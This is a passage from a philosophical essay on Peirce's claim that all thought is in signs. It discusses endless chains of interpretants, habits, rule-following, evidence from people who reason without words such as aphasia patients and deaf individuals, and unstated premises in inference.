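The index, a sign with a physical connection to its object, remedies the backward problem. Light from the hill reaches the man's eyes and causes his first thought, so this thought can be about the thing on the hill without an earlier thought of it. Peirce had mentioned such connections in 1868, but he held that they did not make a sign represent its object.

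According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce came to value indices through his work in formal logic. In the early 1880s, he and his student Oscar Mitchell developed a logic of "all" and "some". It needed symbols for individual objects that no description singles out. Peirce classed these symbols as indices, so he had to treat indices as an essential part of logic.

An index can also keep a thought connected to its object when opinions about the object change. The man was wrong about the cyclist, but the light still connected his thought with the car. Misak describes how this lets a word's meaning grow while its reference stays fixed. Physicists have radically revised the concept of mass since Newton, yet they can still be talking about the same thing he was. Peirce wrote as a young man that he believed in "mooring our words by certain applications" and letting their meaning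 change as people learn more.

However, a physical connection alone does not determine which object a thought is about. The light reaching the man's eyes depends on the headlamp, the car's battery and the driver who switched the lamp on. His thought is about the vehicle rather than the battery because of what he goes on to think and do. The index connects the chain to the world, but interpretants are still needed to narrow down what the thought is about.

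### Ending the chain in a habit

Peirce's remedy for the forward problem was to allow interpretants that are not signs. Jappy (2024), in *The cautionary tale of Peirce's logical interpretant*, quotes an example from a 1907 manuscript. An officer gives the order "Ground arms!", and his men slam the butts of their muskets down. Their action is the interpretant of the order, and it needs no further interpretation.

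A single action cannot be the whole interpretant of a general concept such as "hard", which applies to any number of objects and occasions. In the same manuscript, Peirce looked for the "ultimate" interpretant of such concepts by elimination. He listed four kinds of mental fact that can be general: conceptions, desires, expectations and habits. Another conception would need its own interpretant, and desires and expectations are general only through their connection with concepts. That left habits, or more exactly changes of habit. Someone who understands that a stone is hard becomes disposed to act in certain ways, for instance not to try cutting it with a kitchen knife.

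Hookway explains why using a concept can end the chain when defining it cannot. A woman may define "bachelor" as "unmarried adult man", but this doesn't show that she understands the word unless she also understands "unmarried", "adult" and "man", since she might be repeating a phrase she has heard. If she uses the word successfully in her thinking and conversation, there is no further question about whether she understands it.

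Hookway also points out that Peirce gave no reason to think his list of four is complete, and did not rule out habits of inference that have no connection with action. The second gap matters for the endless chain because the owner of the Finnish dictionary could, with enough practice, acquire a habit of passing from each word to its definition and still understand no Finnish. The habits that end the chain have to connect words with what people perceive and do.

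Jappy gives another reason for caution. "Logical interpretant", Peirce's term for the interpretant of a concept, belongs to a group of terms that occurs only in this manuscript, a set of drafts for an article that two magazines rejected. Jappy counts six varieties of logical interpretant in the drafts. He also notes that Peirce said no object corresponds to a logical interpretant, which is hard to reconcile with Peirce's definition of a sign. Jappy thinks such complications led Peirce to abandon the idea, and that much of what scholars have written about it may be incomplete or even nonsense.

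The solution to the endless chain does not depend on that term. In his letter of 1904, Peirce had already allowed interpretants that are not signs. He did so again in *Phaneroscopy*, a draft intended to follow an article of October 1906, where he wrote that each interpretant has its own interpretant until one appears that is no longer a sign. For an intellectual concept, this last interpretant is a settled way the person would behave under conceivable circumstances. Peirce added that it can hardly be called thought, because it signifies nothing, and that it belongs to the person's character.

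If the habit is not a thought, it is an exception to the rule that every thought is interpreted by another thought, but not to the wide claim. On the later theory, every thought can still be interpreted, though the interpretation may be an action or a habit.

### Whether the early theory had to fail

Christopher Hookway, in a comment on Short's book, agreed with Short that Peirce's view of signs changed and about which changes mattered most. But he doubted that inconsistency in the early theory forced Peirce to make them. In his view, Peirce needed a better account of what experience contributes to knowledge.

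James Liszka disagrees with Short mainly about how much Peirce gave up. Short thinks that only the early theory makes chains of signs endless, while Liszka and David Savan find endless chains in all of Peirce's accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Peirce never explicitly renounced endless chains but the idea became less prominent. Peirce came to think that a chain of signs tends towards an ideal end at which people understand the object completely and need no further interpretant. Liszka otherwise thinks well of Short's book and accepts its account of purpose in Peirce's later theory, but he complains that it neglects the parts of the theory about evaluating arguments and about how signs work in inquiry and communication.

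Hookway seems right that the early theory was not inconsistent. An endless series involves no contradiction, and the history of the index suggests that new work in logic changed Peirce's mind. But the 1868 theory does not explain what connects thoughts with things or how a series of feelings comes to mean anything. Short's charge is strongest as a complaint about these missing explanations. He and Hookway hold similar views on the backward problem, since explaining how thoughts connect with their objects is a large part of explaining experience.

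### Rules that need no further interpretation

Wittgenstein discussed a similar chain in *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagined a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding two. After 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil may interpret the explanation to fit what he wrote, for instance as "add two up to 1000 and four after that".

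In section 201, Wittgenstein described a paradox. If any action can be interpreted as agreeing with a rule, it can also be interpreted as conflicting with it, so there is neither agreement nor conflict. He thought the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, which shows in the way people give one interpretation after another, as if each satisfied them until they thought of the next. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call following the rule or going against it.

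Wittgenstein proposed to use "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. Peirce's habits are not interpretations in this narrow sense, so the two agree that understanding has to end in something other than another formula. But for Peirce it ends in a habit that an individual acquires and can change, while Wittgenstein put more weight on shared customs.

Saul Kripke drew a more sceptical conclusion in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both rules. If she once told herself to count two heaps of marbles together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke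 argued that nothing in her past behaviour or her mind makes it true that she meant plus.

Kripke's argument goes further than Peirce's claim about a single moment, because even a perfect record of the woman's whole past would not satisfy his sceptic. Peirce could reply that she had a habit of adding and would have answered 125 if someone had asked her earlier. Kripke rejected a similar reply that appealed to dispositions. A person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, but addition applies to all numbers. People also make systematic mistakes. A woman who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong answers, yet she may still mean addition, so what she is disposed to say does not determine what she ought to say.

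Peirce has a partial answer to the problem of mistakes. Hookway explains that Peirce distinguished habits from mere dispositions. People acquire habits by repeating an action, in imagination as well as outwardly, and can control them. Peirce compared trying to form a habit to giving a command to one's future self. A woman who forgets to carry when adding can notice the mistake and train herself to stop. But Peirce's account of self-control does not answer the sceptic, who will ask whether the standard she uses to correct herself is addition or some variant of it.

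Kripke's solution was to deny that any fact about the woman alone makes it true that she means addition. He held that other people are entitled to say she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough. Peirce also appealed to a community in 1868, but his appeal was to what inquirers would conclude in the long run, and he thought there was a truth for them to find. Many readers, including John McDowell, object that Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein a paradox that Wittgenstein dismisses as a misunderstanding in section 201. Peirce's reply to the endless chain needs only the less controversial point that people can understand a sign without producing another sign to explain it.

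### The objector who sees no need of signs

Peirce returned to the basic question in drafts of *Prolegomena to an Apology for Pragmaticism* (1906). The drafts open by proposing a diagram of the course of thought, and a general objects that nobody needs a diagram when the thought itself is present. Peirce wished he had asked the general why he used maps on campaign when the country was right there. In the published article, the general admits that even if he knew the country perfectly, he would want a map to stick pins in to mark the two armies' expected movements. Peirce replied that a diagram of a discussion has the same advantage.

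This shows that signs are useful in reasoning, but not that reasoning requires them. In the drafts of *Prolegomena to an Apology for Pragmaticism*, Peirce introduced a "burly objector" who does not see that reasoning needs signs at all. Peirce conceded that although the premise of a necessary argument is a sign that the conclusion is true, this does not prove that anyone needs signs to draw the conclusion. He answered that thoughts are signs, and so are the particular acts of thinking in which they occur.

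Peirce then admitted that this answer needs a proof. Thoughts evidently refer to objects, but a sign must also lead an interpretant to refer to the same object, and he wrote that it is "not immediately evident" that a thought must do this by its nature. He refused to base the proof on the fact that people think in dialogue with themselves, because that might be a peculiarity of human minds and he wanted to know "the essential nature of thought."

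Peirce's own reason was that a thought is essentially designed to produce a habit of thinking, if not also of conduct. He imagined a mathematician who touches a live wire and dies just as an illuminating idea occurs to him. Peirce called this idea unfinished, and asked what a thought could be if it did not lead to further thought.

The example does not establish that a thought must have an interpretant. A letter is meant to reach a reader, but it is still a letter if it burns in the post. The mathematician's idea may likewise have been a complete thought that did not serve its purpose. If Peirce requires only that the idea could have led to further thought, the idea is still a sign, and the wide claim holds in this weaker form.

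Because Peirce was asking what thought must be, no number of observations of people thinking in signs could prove him right, but observations could still count against him. In the same drafts, he wrote that what exists proves what may be, but not what must be. He used this principle against people who confine reasoning to human consciousness, citing honeybees, whose comb is a solution to a geometrical problem. By the same principle, a single clear case of thought that nothing could interpret would refute the wide claim.

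## Evidence from people who think without words

Some people appear to reason well without words. If they do, the claim that all thought is in language is false. The wider claim that all thought is in signs could still be true, because these people may be using images, gestures, numerals or some other kind of sign.

### Galton's dispute with Max Müller

In 1887 the Oxford philologist Friedrich Max Müller published *The Science of Thought*, in which he argued that thought and language are identical. Pearson recounts in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that Müller also applied this view to evolution, concluding that an immense gap separates human minds from those of animals because only humans speak. Galton, an English scientist who had collected statistics on mental imagery, replied in the journal *Nature* that one man who thought without words would disprove the theory, and he offered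 himself as the example. Müller's *Three Introductory Lectures on the Science of Thought* reprints the letters that followed.

Galton wrote that he could repair a mechanical device or plan a billiard shot without thinking of a single word. When he fenced he had no time for words, because he formed them silently no faster than he spoke them. He also did simple mathematics this way. To find how many times a clock strikes in twelve hours, he would write 1, 2 … with 12, 11 … underneath. Each of the twelve columns adds to 13, and together they count every stroke twice, so the answer is 13 × 6 = 78.

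Müller answered that most of this was not thinking. He defined thinking as adding and subtracting, by which he meant combining and separating concepts, and he compared Galton's repairs to the work of beavers and bees. He agreed that chess requires thought, but said a player who moves a castle by the rules uses the concept the word "castle" carries, even if he never says it. In the same way, a man can pay a cabman half a crown without saying "two shillings and sixpence". Müller also pointed out that Galton had spoken of inhibiting mental words, which implies that the words were there.

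Galton's reply to this last point is the best argument in the exchange. He had been considering whether pulling down a tobacconist's shop would make room for a new street. When he pictured the shop, he also imagined its smell, which he suppressed because it was irrelevant. He wrote that words came to him in the same way, by association with what he was thinking about. If he was right, a word can be present during reasoning without contributing to it.

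The biologist George Romanes noticed that the two men were discussing different questions. One was whether people could ever have acquired concepts without names, and the other was whether they need words each time they think. Romanes compared words to scaffolding, which builders need to put up a house but not to keep it standing. He also wanted evidence that opponents could check, unlike Galton's report about himself, and found it in people who suddenly lose their language through aphasia but whose ability to reason may remain intact.

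Müller replied that he had never meant that people must say their words aloud or rehearse them silently. He also conceded that words are "by no means the only possible signs" and that three raised fingers can express a sum as well as the word "three". This concession brings him close to the wide claim, and it makes the language claim true only if "word" covers any sign for a concept. Galton later taught himself to do arithmetic with smells as signs, counting two whiffs of peppermint as one of camphor.

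### Ballard's question about the world

Galton had spoken English since childhood, so Müller could always say that words had shaped his wordless thinking. Melville Ballard's case was a better test, because he lost his hearing in infancy and did not begin school until he was nearly eleven. He later taught at the National College for the deaf in Washington, and William James quoted his recollections in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

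Ballard wrote that he began to ask himself how the world came into being when he was about eight, on rides with his father. He once looked at a large old stump and wondered whether the first man had risen out of it. He then reflected that the stump was the remains of a tree that had grown out of the ground like the young ones nearby, so he dismissed the idea as absurd. He supposed that the sun went into a hole in the west and travelled back through a tube in the earth.

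James concluded that it makes little difference what kind of "mind-stuff" a person thinks in. In section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein wanted to ask Ballard whether he was certain that he had correctly translated his wordless thought into words. He did not accuse Ballard of misremembering, but he called such recollections a queer phenomenon of memory and said he did not know what anyone could conclude from them about the person's past.

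This doubt is most serious for the question about the world. A boy may gaze at the sky, feel puzzled, and after learning English remember the feeling as that question. The reasoning about the stump is harder to explain this way, because it has steps and led him to reject an idea, but we have it only in an adult's sentences. Ballard also says that his mother once pointed to the sky to tell him of a being who lived there, and that he asked her whether it was the sun, the moon or a star. If she had written this down the same day, we would have evidence of his curiosity that did not depend on his later translation.

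Ballard's case does not contradict the wide claim. He and his family communicated by what he called "natural signs or pantomime", and James thought Ballard reasoned in visual and tactile images.

More recent evidence comes from deaf children whose hearing parents do not know a sign language, and who may spend years with little or no exposure to any language. According to *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), this harms many aspects of their thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics, work out chains of causes and acquire a rich knowledge of the world. This counts against the view that people must have a language before they can develop complex thought, though it suggests that language helps a great deal.

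### Reasoning with severe aphasia

More than a century passed before Romanes's suggestion was tested in detail. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men in their fifties with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The researchers wanted to know whether arithmetic relies on grammar, because the two have a similar structure. "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" differ only in the order of the parts, and so do 59 − 13 and 13 − 59.

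| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a spoken sentence such as "The man killed the lion" to one of two pictures (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Name pictures aloud (of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Match a spoken word to a picture (of 66; guessing gives 16.5) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Subtract, with the larger number first or second (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divide, with the larger number first or second (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
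| Calculate expressions with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men could not tell from a sentence who had killed whom, but they knew which number to subtract from which. Few of their mistakes with brackets came from misunderstanding the structure. Ignoring the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6, and no patient made more than four errors of this kind. When the researchers asked S.O. for ever larger numbers that were still below a limit, he wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on. However, he got only 11 of 20 plain divisions right, although he had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training.

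Varley and Michael Siegal had also tested whether a man who had lost his grammar could reason about other minds. They showed him a familiar container with something unexpected inside, and he understood that a person who had not looked would expect the usual contents. Fedorenko and colleagues list further cases in which people with severe aphasia reasoned about causes, found their way around and followed non-verbal instructions.

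The most recent tests, reported in Kean, Fung and colleagues' *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (2026), concern logic. Two men with severe aphasia saw pairs of number lists, such as [5, 7] and [7, 5, 7]. They had to work out the rule that turned the first list into the second and try it on new lists. S.A., apparently the same man as in 2005 and now 78, found 19 of 25 rules. G.S., 50, found 39 of 40. Neither did significantly worse than people without aphasia. Both also scored well above the average for their age on a standard test of completing patterns of shapes.

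These results are strong evidence against the claim that reasoning consists of sentences, but weaker evidence against the claim that it consists of words. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that patients like Varley's have mostly lost grammar, still understand single words well, and may have kept some inner speech. The table shows that all three men did understand single words, matching at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. According to the same paper, the best test would be people who cannot produce meaningful language or match simple words to pictures, and such patients do worse at reasoning.

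Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can easily damage both the language areas and the areas next to them, so many patients will lose both language and reasoning even if neither depends on the other. One patient who keeps his reasoning after losing his language is therefore more informative than many who lose both. This is a good response to the correlations, but it does not identify a patient who has lost all his words and still reasons well.

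The same difficulty affects *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, a study of 14 people who were losing language to a degenerative disease. They watched silent stories about characters with false beliefs, and were less accurate than healthy people at judging whether the endings fitted. Their ability to repeat complex sentences best predicted their scores. This may mean that people use grammar to think about false beliefs, or that the disease damages several abilities together.

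Every patient in these studies had also learned a language long before losing it. Varley and colleagues accept that number words may be important for children learning arithmetic, and that grammar might help. Language could therefore have been necessary at first, as Romanes's scaffolding. The patients show that an adult who has learned a language can still think after losing it, but evidence about whether anyone can think without having learned one first has to come from people like Ballard.

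None of this counts against the wide claim, because numerals and diagrams are signs in Peirce's sense. Varley's patients received their problems in numerals and could write down intermediate steps. S.O. could seldom write the number word for a set of counters, but he always wrote the right numeral. G.S. drew diagrams of some of the rules he had found, including "reverse the numbers".

### The language areas of the healthy brain

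Researchers can use brain imaging to study people who still have their language. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen levels, which rise and fall with nerve cell activity. Researchers first have each person read sentences and strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences, mostly on the left side of the brain, make up that person's language network. They respond to speech, writing and sign language. The researchers then measure the same areas during other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these areas respond little when people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or consider what someone else believes.

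Kean and colleagues applied this method to logic. They scanned 29 healthy adults, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*. For deduction, they compared two kinds of argument:

- Easy: A block that is big can't be yellow. This one is big, so it isn't yellow.
- Hard: A block that is big can't be yellow. This one is yellow, so it isn't big.

The two kinds of argument take about the same amount of reading, but people find the second harder to judge. If people deduce in words, the language network should be more active during the harder arguments, but it was not. The estimated difference was −0.04, compared with a difference of 1.55 between sentences and made-up words. The network was more active when people found a rule for number lists than when they applied one. That difference, 0.26, was small but statistically reliable, so the network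 was not wholly inactive.

The language network also responded strongly to the easy arguments, because people had to read them. If people also used words to draw both kinds of conclusion, and to the same extent, subtracting one response from the other would hide it. Kean and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that people use words too briefly for fMRI to detect, and suggest that electrodes inside the brain might settle the matter.

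Activity in the language network would not prove that a task needs language either. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the network responds when healthy people judge pictures of events. But S.A. and P.R. could make such judgements after injuries had destroyed most of their language network. Perhaps healthy people describe the pictures to themselves without needing to, which is the possibility Galton raised with the tobacconist's smell.

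The same caution applies to *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (Hino, Umejima and colleagues, 2025), which holds that linguistic factors are critically involved in conscious thinking. The researchers scanned native users of Japanese Sign Language during picture puzzles and during signed stories, looking for activity common to both. Such activity would show that the two tasks share something, but patients are still better evidence of whether a person can think without language.

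Other psychologists have asked people to repeat words or syllables while solving a non-verbal problem, and the people sometimes do worse. Kean and colleagues answer that any second task may be distracting. An experimenter has to show that an equally difficult task without words impairs performance less, and many studies do not show this. Repeating syllables also occupies the brain areas that control speech movements, not those that handle grammar and meaning.

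Some linguists reject the conclusion. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts, which people use mainly to communicate with themselves. If by "language" he means one like English or Japanese, he has to explain how S.A. finds rules without understanding simple sentences. If he means an inner system of structure that can survive the loss of English, his view is closer to Fodor's theory of an inner code than to the language claim.

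The imaging results do not show what people think in when they are not using words. Kean and colleagues mention several theories: people may simulate the situation in something like a picture, match it to a remembered pattern, or manipulate abstract symbols by rules. In all three, something in the person stands for the blocks and their colours, so the wide claim could be true whichever theory is right.

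### Thoughts caught at random moments

Some people say they have thoughts that contain no words, images or other symbols. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking. In his method, participants carry a device that beeps at random moments. They note what they were experiencing just before each beep and go through the notes with an interviewer within a day or so. *The Phenomena of Inner Experience* (Heavey and Hurlburt, 2008) reports a study of 30 students using this method. Inner speech occurred in about 26 per cent of the sampled moments, images in 34 per cent and unsymbolized thinking in 22 per cent.

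In *Unsymbolized Thinking*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) describe a woman who was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck. She was sure this was her exact thought, but she had not said "car" or "truck" to herself or pictured either vehicle.

Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book with Hurlburt debating the method, doubts that people describe even their current experience accurately. Hurlburt's method also requires them to remember the experience and discuss it with an interviewer, whose questions may affect what they say. Carruthers suggests, more specifically, that when the beep sounds, the woman quickly and unconsciously works out from her circumstances what she must have been thinking, and because she finds no sentence or picture, she reports a thought without either. Experiments in which people misexplain their own choices make this suspicion reasonable, but her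 report could still be true, because she may have interpreted herself correctly.

This is the only evidence so far that seems to threaten the wide claim, because the participants deny that they used symbols of any kind. But they are describing how the thought felt, and Peirce required only that a thought stand for something to whatever interprets it. The woman's thought was about her friend's vehicle and led to her note and her interview answers, so it can be a sign even if it did not feel like one. The method could never find a thought that nothing interprets, because it collects only thoughts that participants have interpreted and described.

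### People with little inner speech

People differ greatly in how they say they think. James had an intelligent friend who could form no image of his own breakfast table but simply "knew" that it seated four and had a white cloth. James suspected that this knowledge consisted entirely of words. But some of Galton's correspondents told him they could not think at all without mental pictures.

In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested whether such differences affect what people can do. They used a questionnaire to select 46 adults who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot. The first group remembered lists of words less well and had more difficulty deciding whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. The groups did equally well at switching between tasks, although earlier research had suggested that people do this by giving themselves silent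 instructions.

Both weaknesses involve words, either keeping them in mind or comparing their sounds. This fits the view that inner speech is one useful tool among several. But the groups differed in what they reported, and a person who seldom notices inner speech may still use some. The first group also had a language. The study therefore counts against the idea that everybody thinks in a constant inner monologue, but only indirectly against the language claim.

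### What an observer can detect

In all these cases, researchers learned of the wordless thought through some outward sign. Ballard wrote his recollections, S.A. wrote numerals, G.S. drew diagrams and Hurlburt's participants made notes. This gives some support to Peirce's premise that people can know thought only from outward facts, at least where the thoughts are someone else's. But a study can include only thoughts that leave something to record, so its results would look the same however many thoughts left nothing. The evidence also doesn't show that Hurlburt's participants learned of their own thoughts by reading their notes.

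An observer can sometimes detect silent words without help from the thinker's voice or hands. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who had severe paralysis and electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. They imagined saying sentences the researchers gave them, and a computer program learned to match their brain activity to the words. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the program got up to 74 per cent of the words right. The researchers could also detect number words when participants silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had told them to count in words.

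Ryle had conceded that nobody else can overhear a person's silent monologue, and this is no longer entirely true. Those participants counted in unexpressed words, yet the researchers could know the words from an outward fact, as Peirce's argument requires. The method worked much less well when the researchers asked open questions and let the participants think what they liked. The program's output then mostly made no sense. The program could also produce only words, so if the woman with the leap year had such electrodes, it might pick up a silent "two days left over", but not the calendar she had pictured.

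## Reasoning that people use but do not state

Even a device that picked up every silent word would miss part of most arguments, because people leave out premises when they talk to themselves. In his first paper of 1868, Peirce gave the example of a man who says to himself, "Aristotle is a man; therefore, he is fallible". The conclusion follows only if something else is true, such as that all men are fallible. If the man thought this without saying it, he seems to have had a thought that was not in signs, and the claim that all thought is in signs would be false.

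Peirce answered that the man did think the missing premise, "so far as this is said in his therefore". The word "therefore" is a sign, and by using it the man indicates that being fallible follows from being a man. Peirce had written in an earlier draft that nobody can pretend the man thought the premise any further than that. He concluded in the published paper that anyone who asks whether the man thought it only wants him to express more distinctly what he has already said, and is not asking about a fact.

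This answer protects the wide claim, but it relies too much on "therefore", which shows that there is a connection without showing which one. The word would fit equally well if the man believed that all animals are fallible.

Peirce's second paper distinguishes how a formal logician and a psychologist treat an argument with an unstated premise. The logician considers only the words of the argument, and takes them to imply whatever fact would make it conclusive. The psychologist asks whether the premises a particular person reasoned from would justify the conclusion, perhaps with the help of other things that person already believed. Peirce said that the missing premise is a matter of meaning for the logician. It is a matter of fact for the psychologist, since two people can say the same words to themselves and rely on different beliefs.

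Peirce also tried to explain why people leave so much out. When reasoning is easy and natural, he wrote, its premises "sink into insignificance and oblivion", however complex they are. If he was right, people have the most trouble reporting the steps that come easily to them.

### Why something always remains unstated

The man could easily add "all men are fallible" to his argument. But however much he adds, he will still be relying on something he has not stated. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), made this point with a dialogue that takes place after the famous race. Carroll's example comes from Euclid, but the argument about Aristotle works just as well:

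- A. All men are fallible.
- B. Aristotle is a man.
- Z. Aristotle is fallible.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but does not yet accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles therefore asks him to accept another premise:

- C. If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write C in his notebook. He then points out that he might accept A, B and C and still not accept Z, so Achilles needs yet another premise:

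- D. If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The same thing happens with D. Months later Achilles is still writing, and by the Tortoise's count they have reached a thousand and one steps.

Peirce's reply about Achilles does not help here, because Carroll's added premises get longer instead of shorter. C mentions two earlier statements, D mentions three, and the thousandth added premise would mention 1,001. Even if Achilles could write the endless list in two seconds, the Tortoise would have accepted every premise on it and still not have drawn the conclusion.

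Achilles goes wrong by treating the step from premises to conclusion as one more statement for the Tortoise to accept. To get to Z, the Tortoise has to do something with A and B. If C were a silent or unconscious thought instead of a line in the notebook, the Tortoise would still have to use it. So the unstated part of an argument cannot consist entirely of unstated premises.

Peirce thought that the unstated part of reasoning was habit. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he wrote that "some habit of mind", inborn or acquired, determines which inference people draw from given premises. They need not know what the habit is. In *Grounds of Validity of the Laws of Logic* (1869), he compared a man who reasons well without understanding the principles of reasoning to one who plays billiards well without understanding mechanics.

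The same paper, published 26 years before the Tortoise's argument, in effect contains a reply to it. Peirce held that admitting that every M is P means admitting that one may infer "S is P" from "S is M". On this view, if the Tortoise denies that Z follows, he has not really accepted A. The Tortoise could answer that he admits the inference is good but still does not make it. Peirce can rule this out only if accepting a general statement includes being ready to apply it, which fits his later view that understanding ends in a habit.

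This adds another possibility in the Aristotle case. The man may believe that all men are fallible and use this belief as a premise. He may instead have a habit of passing from "he is a man" to "he is fallible", without ever having formed the general belief. He would say the same words to himself either way.

### When one thought leads to another

A person can habitually pass from one thought to another without reasoning. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes a depressive who regularly thinks "I am having so much fun" and then, because of that thought, "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought directly causes the second, but he does not infer the second from the first. Boghossian contrasts him with a person who remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet. Unlike the depressive, she takes her first thought to support her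 second, and she draws her conclusion because of this. Boghossian holds that all inference must meet this requirement, which he calls the Taking Condition.

The condition matters for unexpressed reasoning because something hidden can cause a conclusion without being a reason for it. If the woman in the leap-year example had pictured a calendar that merely reminded her of the word "Tuesday", the picture would have caused her answer but would not have been part of any reasoning.

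It is hard to say what "taking" is. If it is a belief that the streets are wet if it rained, and she uses that belief as another premise, Carroll's endless list begins again. In 2012 Boghossian found no satisfactory account. Boghossian (2018) is more hopeful in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, where he compares taking to a tennis player's general intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This intention controls each stroke without the player having to infer what to do. Boghossian admits that in quick, effortless inferences people do not seem to take their premises to support their conclusions, but says that they do so tacitly.

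McHugh and Way (2016) object in *Against the Taking Condition* that the condition demands too much of reasoners. Boghossian himself had worried about a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree. The boy thinks that his friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so his friend must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, but the boy may not have the concept of one thing supporting another. If he lacks it, he cannot believe that his premises support his conclusion, and it is not clear how he could believe this even tacitly.

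The objection seems right if taking is a belief about support. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's paper, concluded that philosophers should drop the condition. But the condition also has weaker versions. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) argue that someone implicitly takes premises to support a conclusion if rules built into his mind guide the step, and explicitly does so if he is also disposed to endorse it. McHugh and Way mention the idea that a person takes his premises to support his conclusion simply by reasoning from one to the other, which is close to what Peirce said about "therefore". Under either version, the boy can reason. The depressive presumably would not endorse the step from his fun to the world's suffering, so he does not meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explicit version.

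Boghossian rejects the proposal that a premise is a person's reason if he would give it when asked. What someone would say can be very good evidence of his reason, but part of what makes a premise his reason is that it led him to the conclusion, and nothing he says later can make that true.

### A test for an unstated premise

An investigator can look for an unstated premise as Peirce looked for a hidden syllogism, by considering what the person says and does. If the man was relying on the premise that all men are fallible, then, other things being equal:

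1. He will accept it if somebody puts it to him.
2. If he comes to think it false, he will withdraw his conclusion or look for another reason.
3. He will draw the same conclusion about other men, but will not draw it on this ground about things that are not men.
4. He will act accordingly, for instance by checking Aristotle's description of an animal against the animal.

A person's agreement with a premise is weak evidence that they relied on it, because nearly everybody will agree that all men are fallible whether or not they were using that premise. Their conclusions about changed cases are more informative. The table shows what four possible premises imply about three such cases.

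| Possible premise | Aristotle's cook, who never wrote a book | Aristotle's horse | A reasoning animal from another planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any man who writes many books is fallible | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| All men are fallible | Fallible | Nothing | Nothing |
| All rational animals are fallible | Fallible | Nothing | Fallible |
| All animals are fallible | Fallible | Fallible | Fallible |

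Suppose the man says at once that the cook is fallible, but has no idea whether a horse can be. His answer about the cook counts against the premise about writers, and his answer about the horse counts against the one about all animals. Both answers fit the premises about men and about rational animals. If he thinks that men are the only rational animals, these two premises imply the same thing about every creature he believes to exist. Getting him to reject one of them does not help tell them apart either. If a friend convinces him that a certain oracle, a man, has never been wrong and never could be, he has to give up both.

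The two premises differ in what they imply about a visitor from another planet, but the reasoner has probably never thought about one. If he now says that the visitor would be fallible, he may have worked this out on the spot. Perhaps nothing about him at the time settled which premise he was using. A habit of expecting mistakes from men would also pass the test. The habit would differ from the belief only if he still expected mistakes after sincerely giving up the belief.

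The test can also miss a premise that a person did use, if he has another good reason for the same conclusion. The man may also have read Aristotle's false claim that women have fewer teeth than men. If he then stops believing that all men are fallible, he will still think Aristotle was, even though he was relying on the general belief when he said "therefore".

Changed cases work better when the possible methods make different questions easy. An experimenter could ask the woman with the leap year about one that begins on a Thursday. If she had divided 366 by seven and counted the two days left over, she should say "Friday" almost at once. If she had only remembered 2024, she should need longer. But by then she has written out the division, so she may use it for the new question even if she did not use it for the first.

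Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving a task to many people instead of questioning one person repeatedly. They vary one feature of the task between people and see whether the answers change. They can then ask people what influenced them and compare these reports with the experimental result.

### What the shoppers said

A person explaining her reasons may omit something that influenced her, or invent a reason that had no influence. If she only omits something, her account is accurate but incomplete. Peirce defended the syllogism in 1869 as this kind of description. He compared it to a surveyor's map, which leaves out the blades of grass without implying that there are none.

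The best-known evidence that people can fail to recognize what influenced their choices comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why they had chosen as they did, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everybody denied that it might have had an effect when the researchers asked about it directly.

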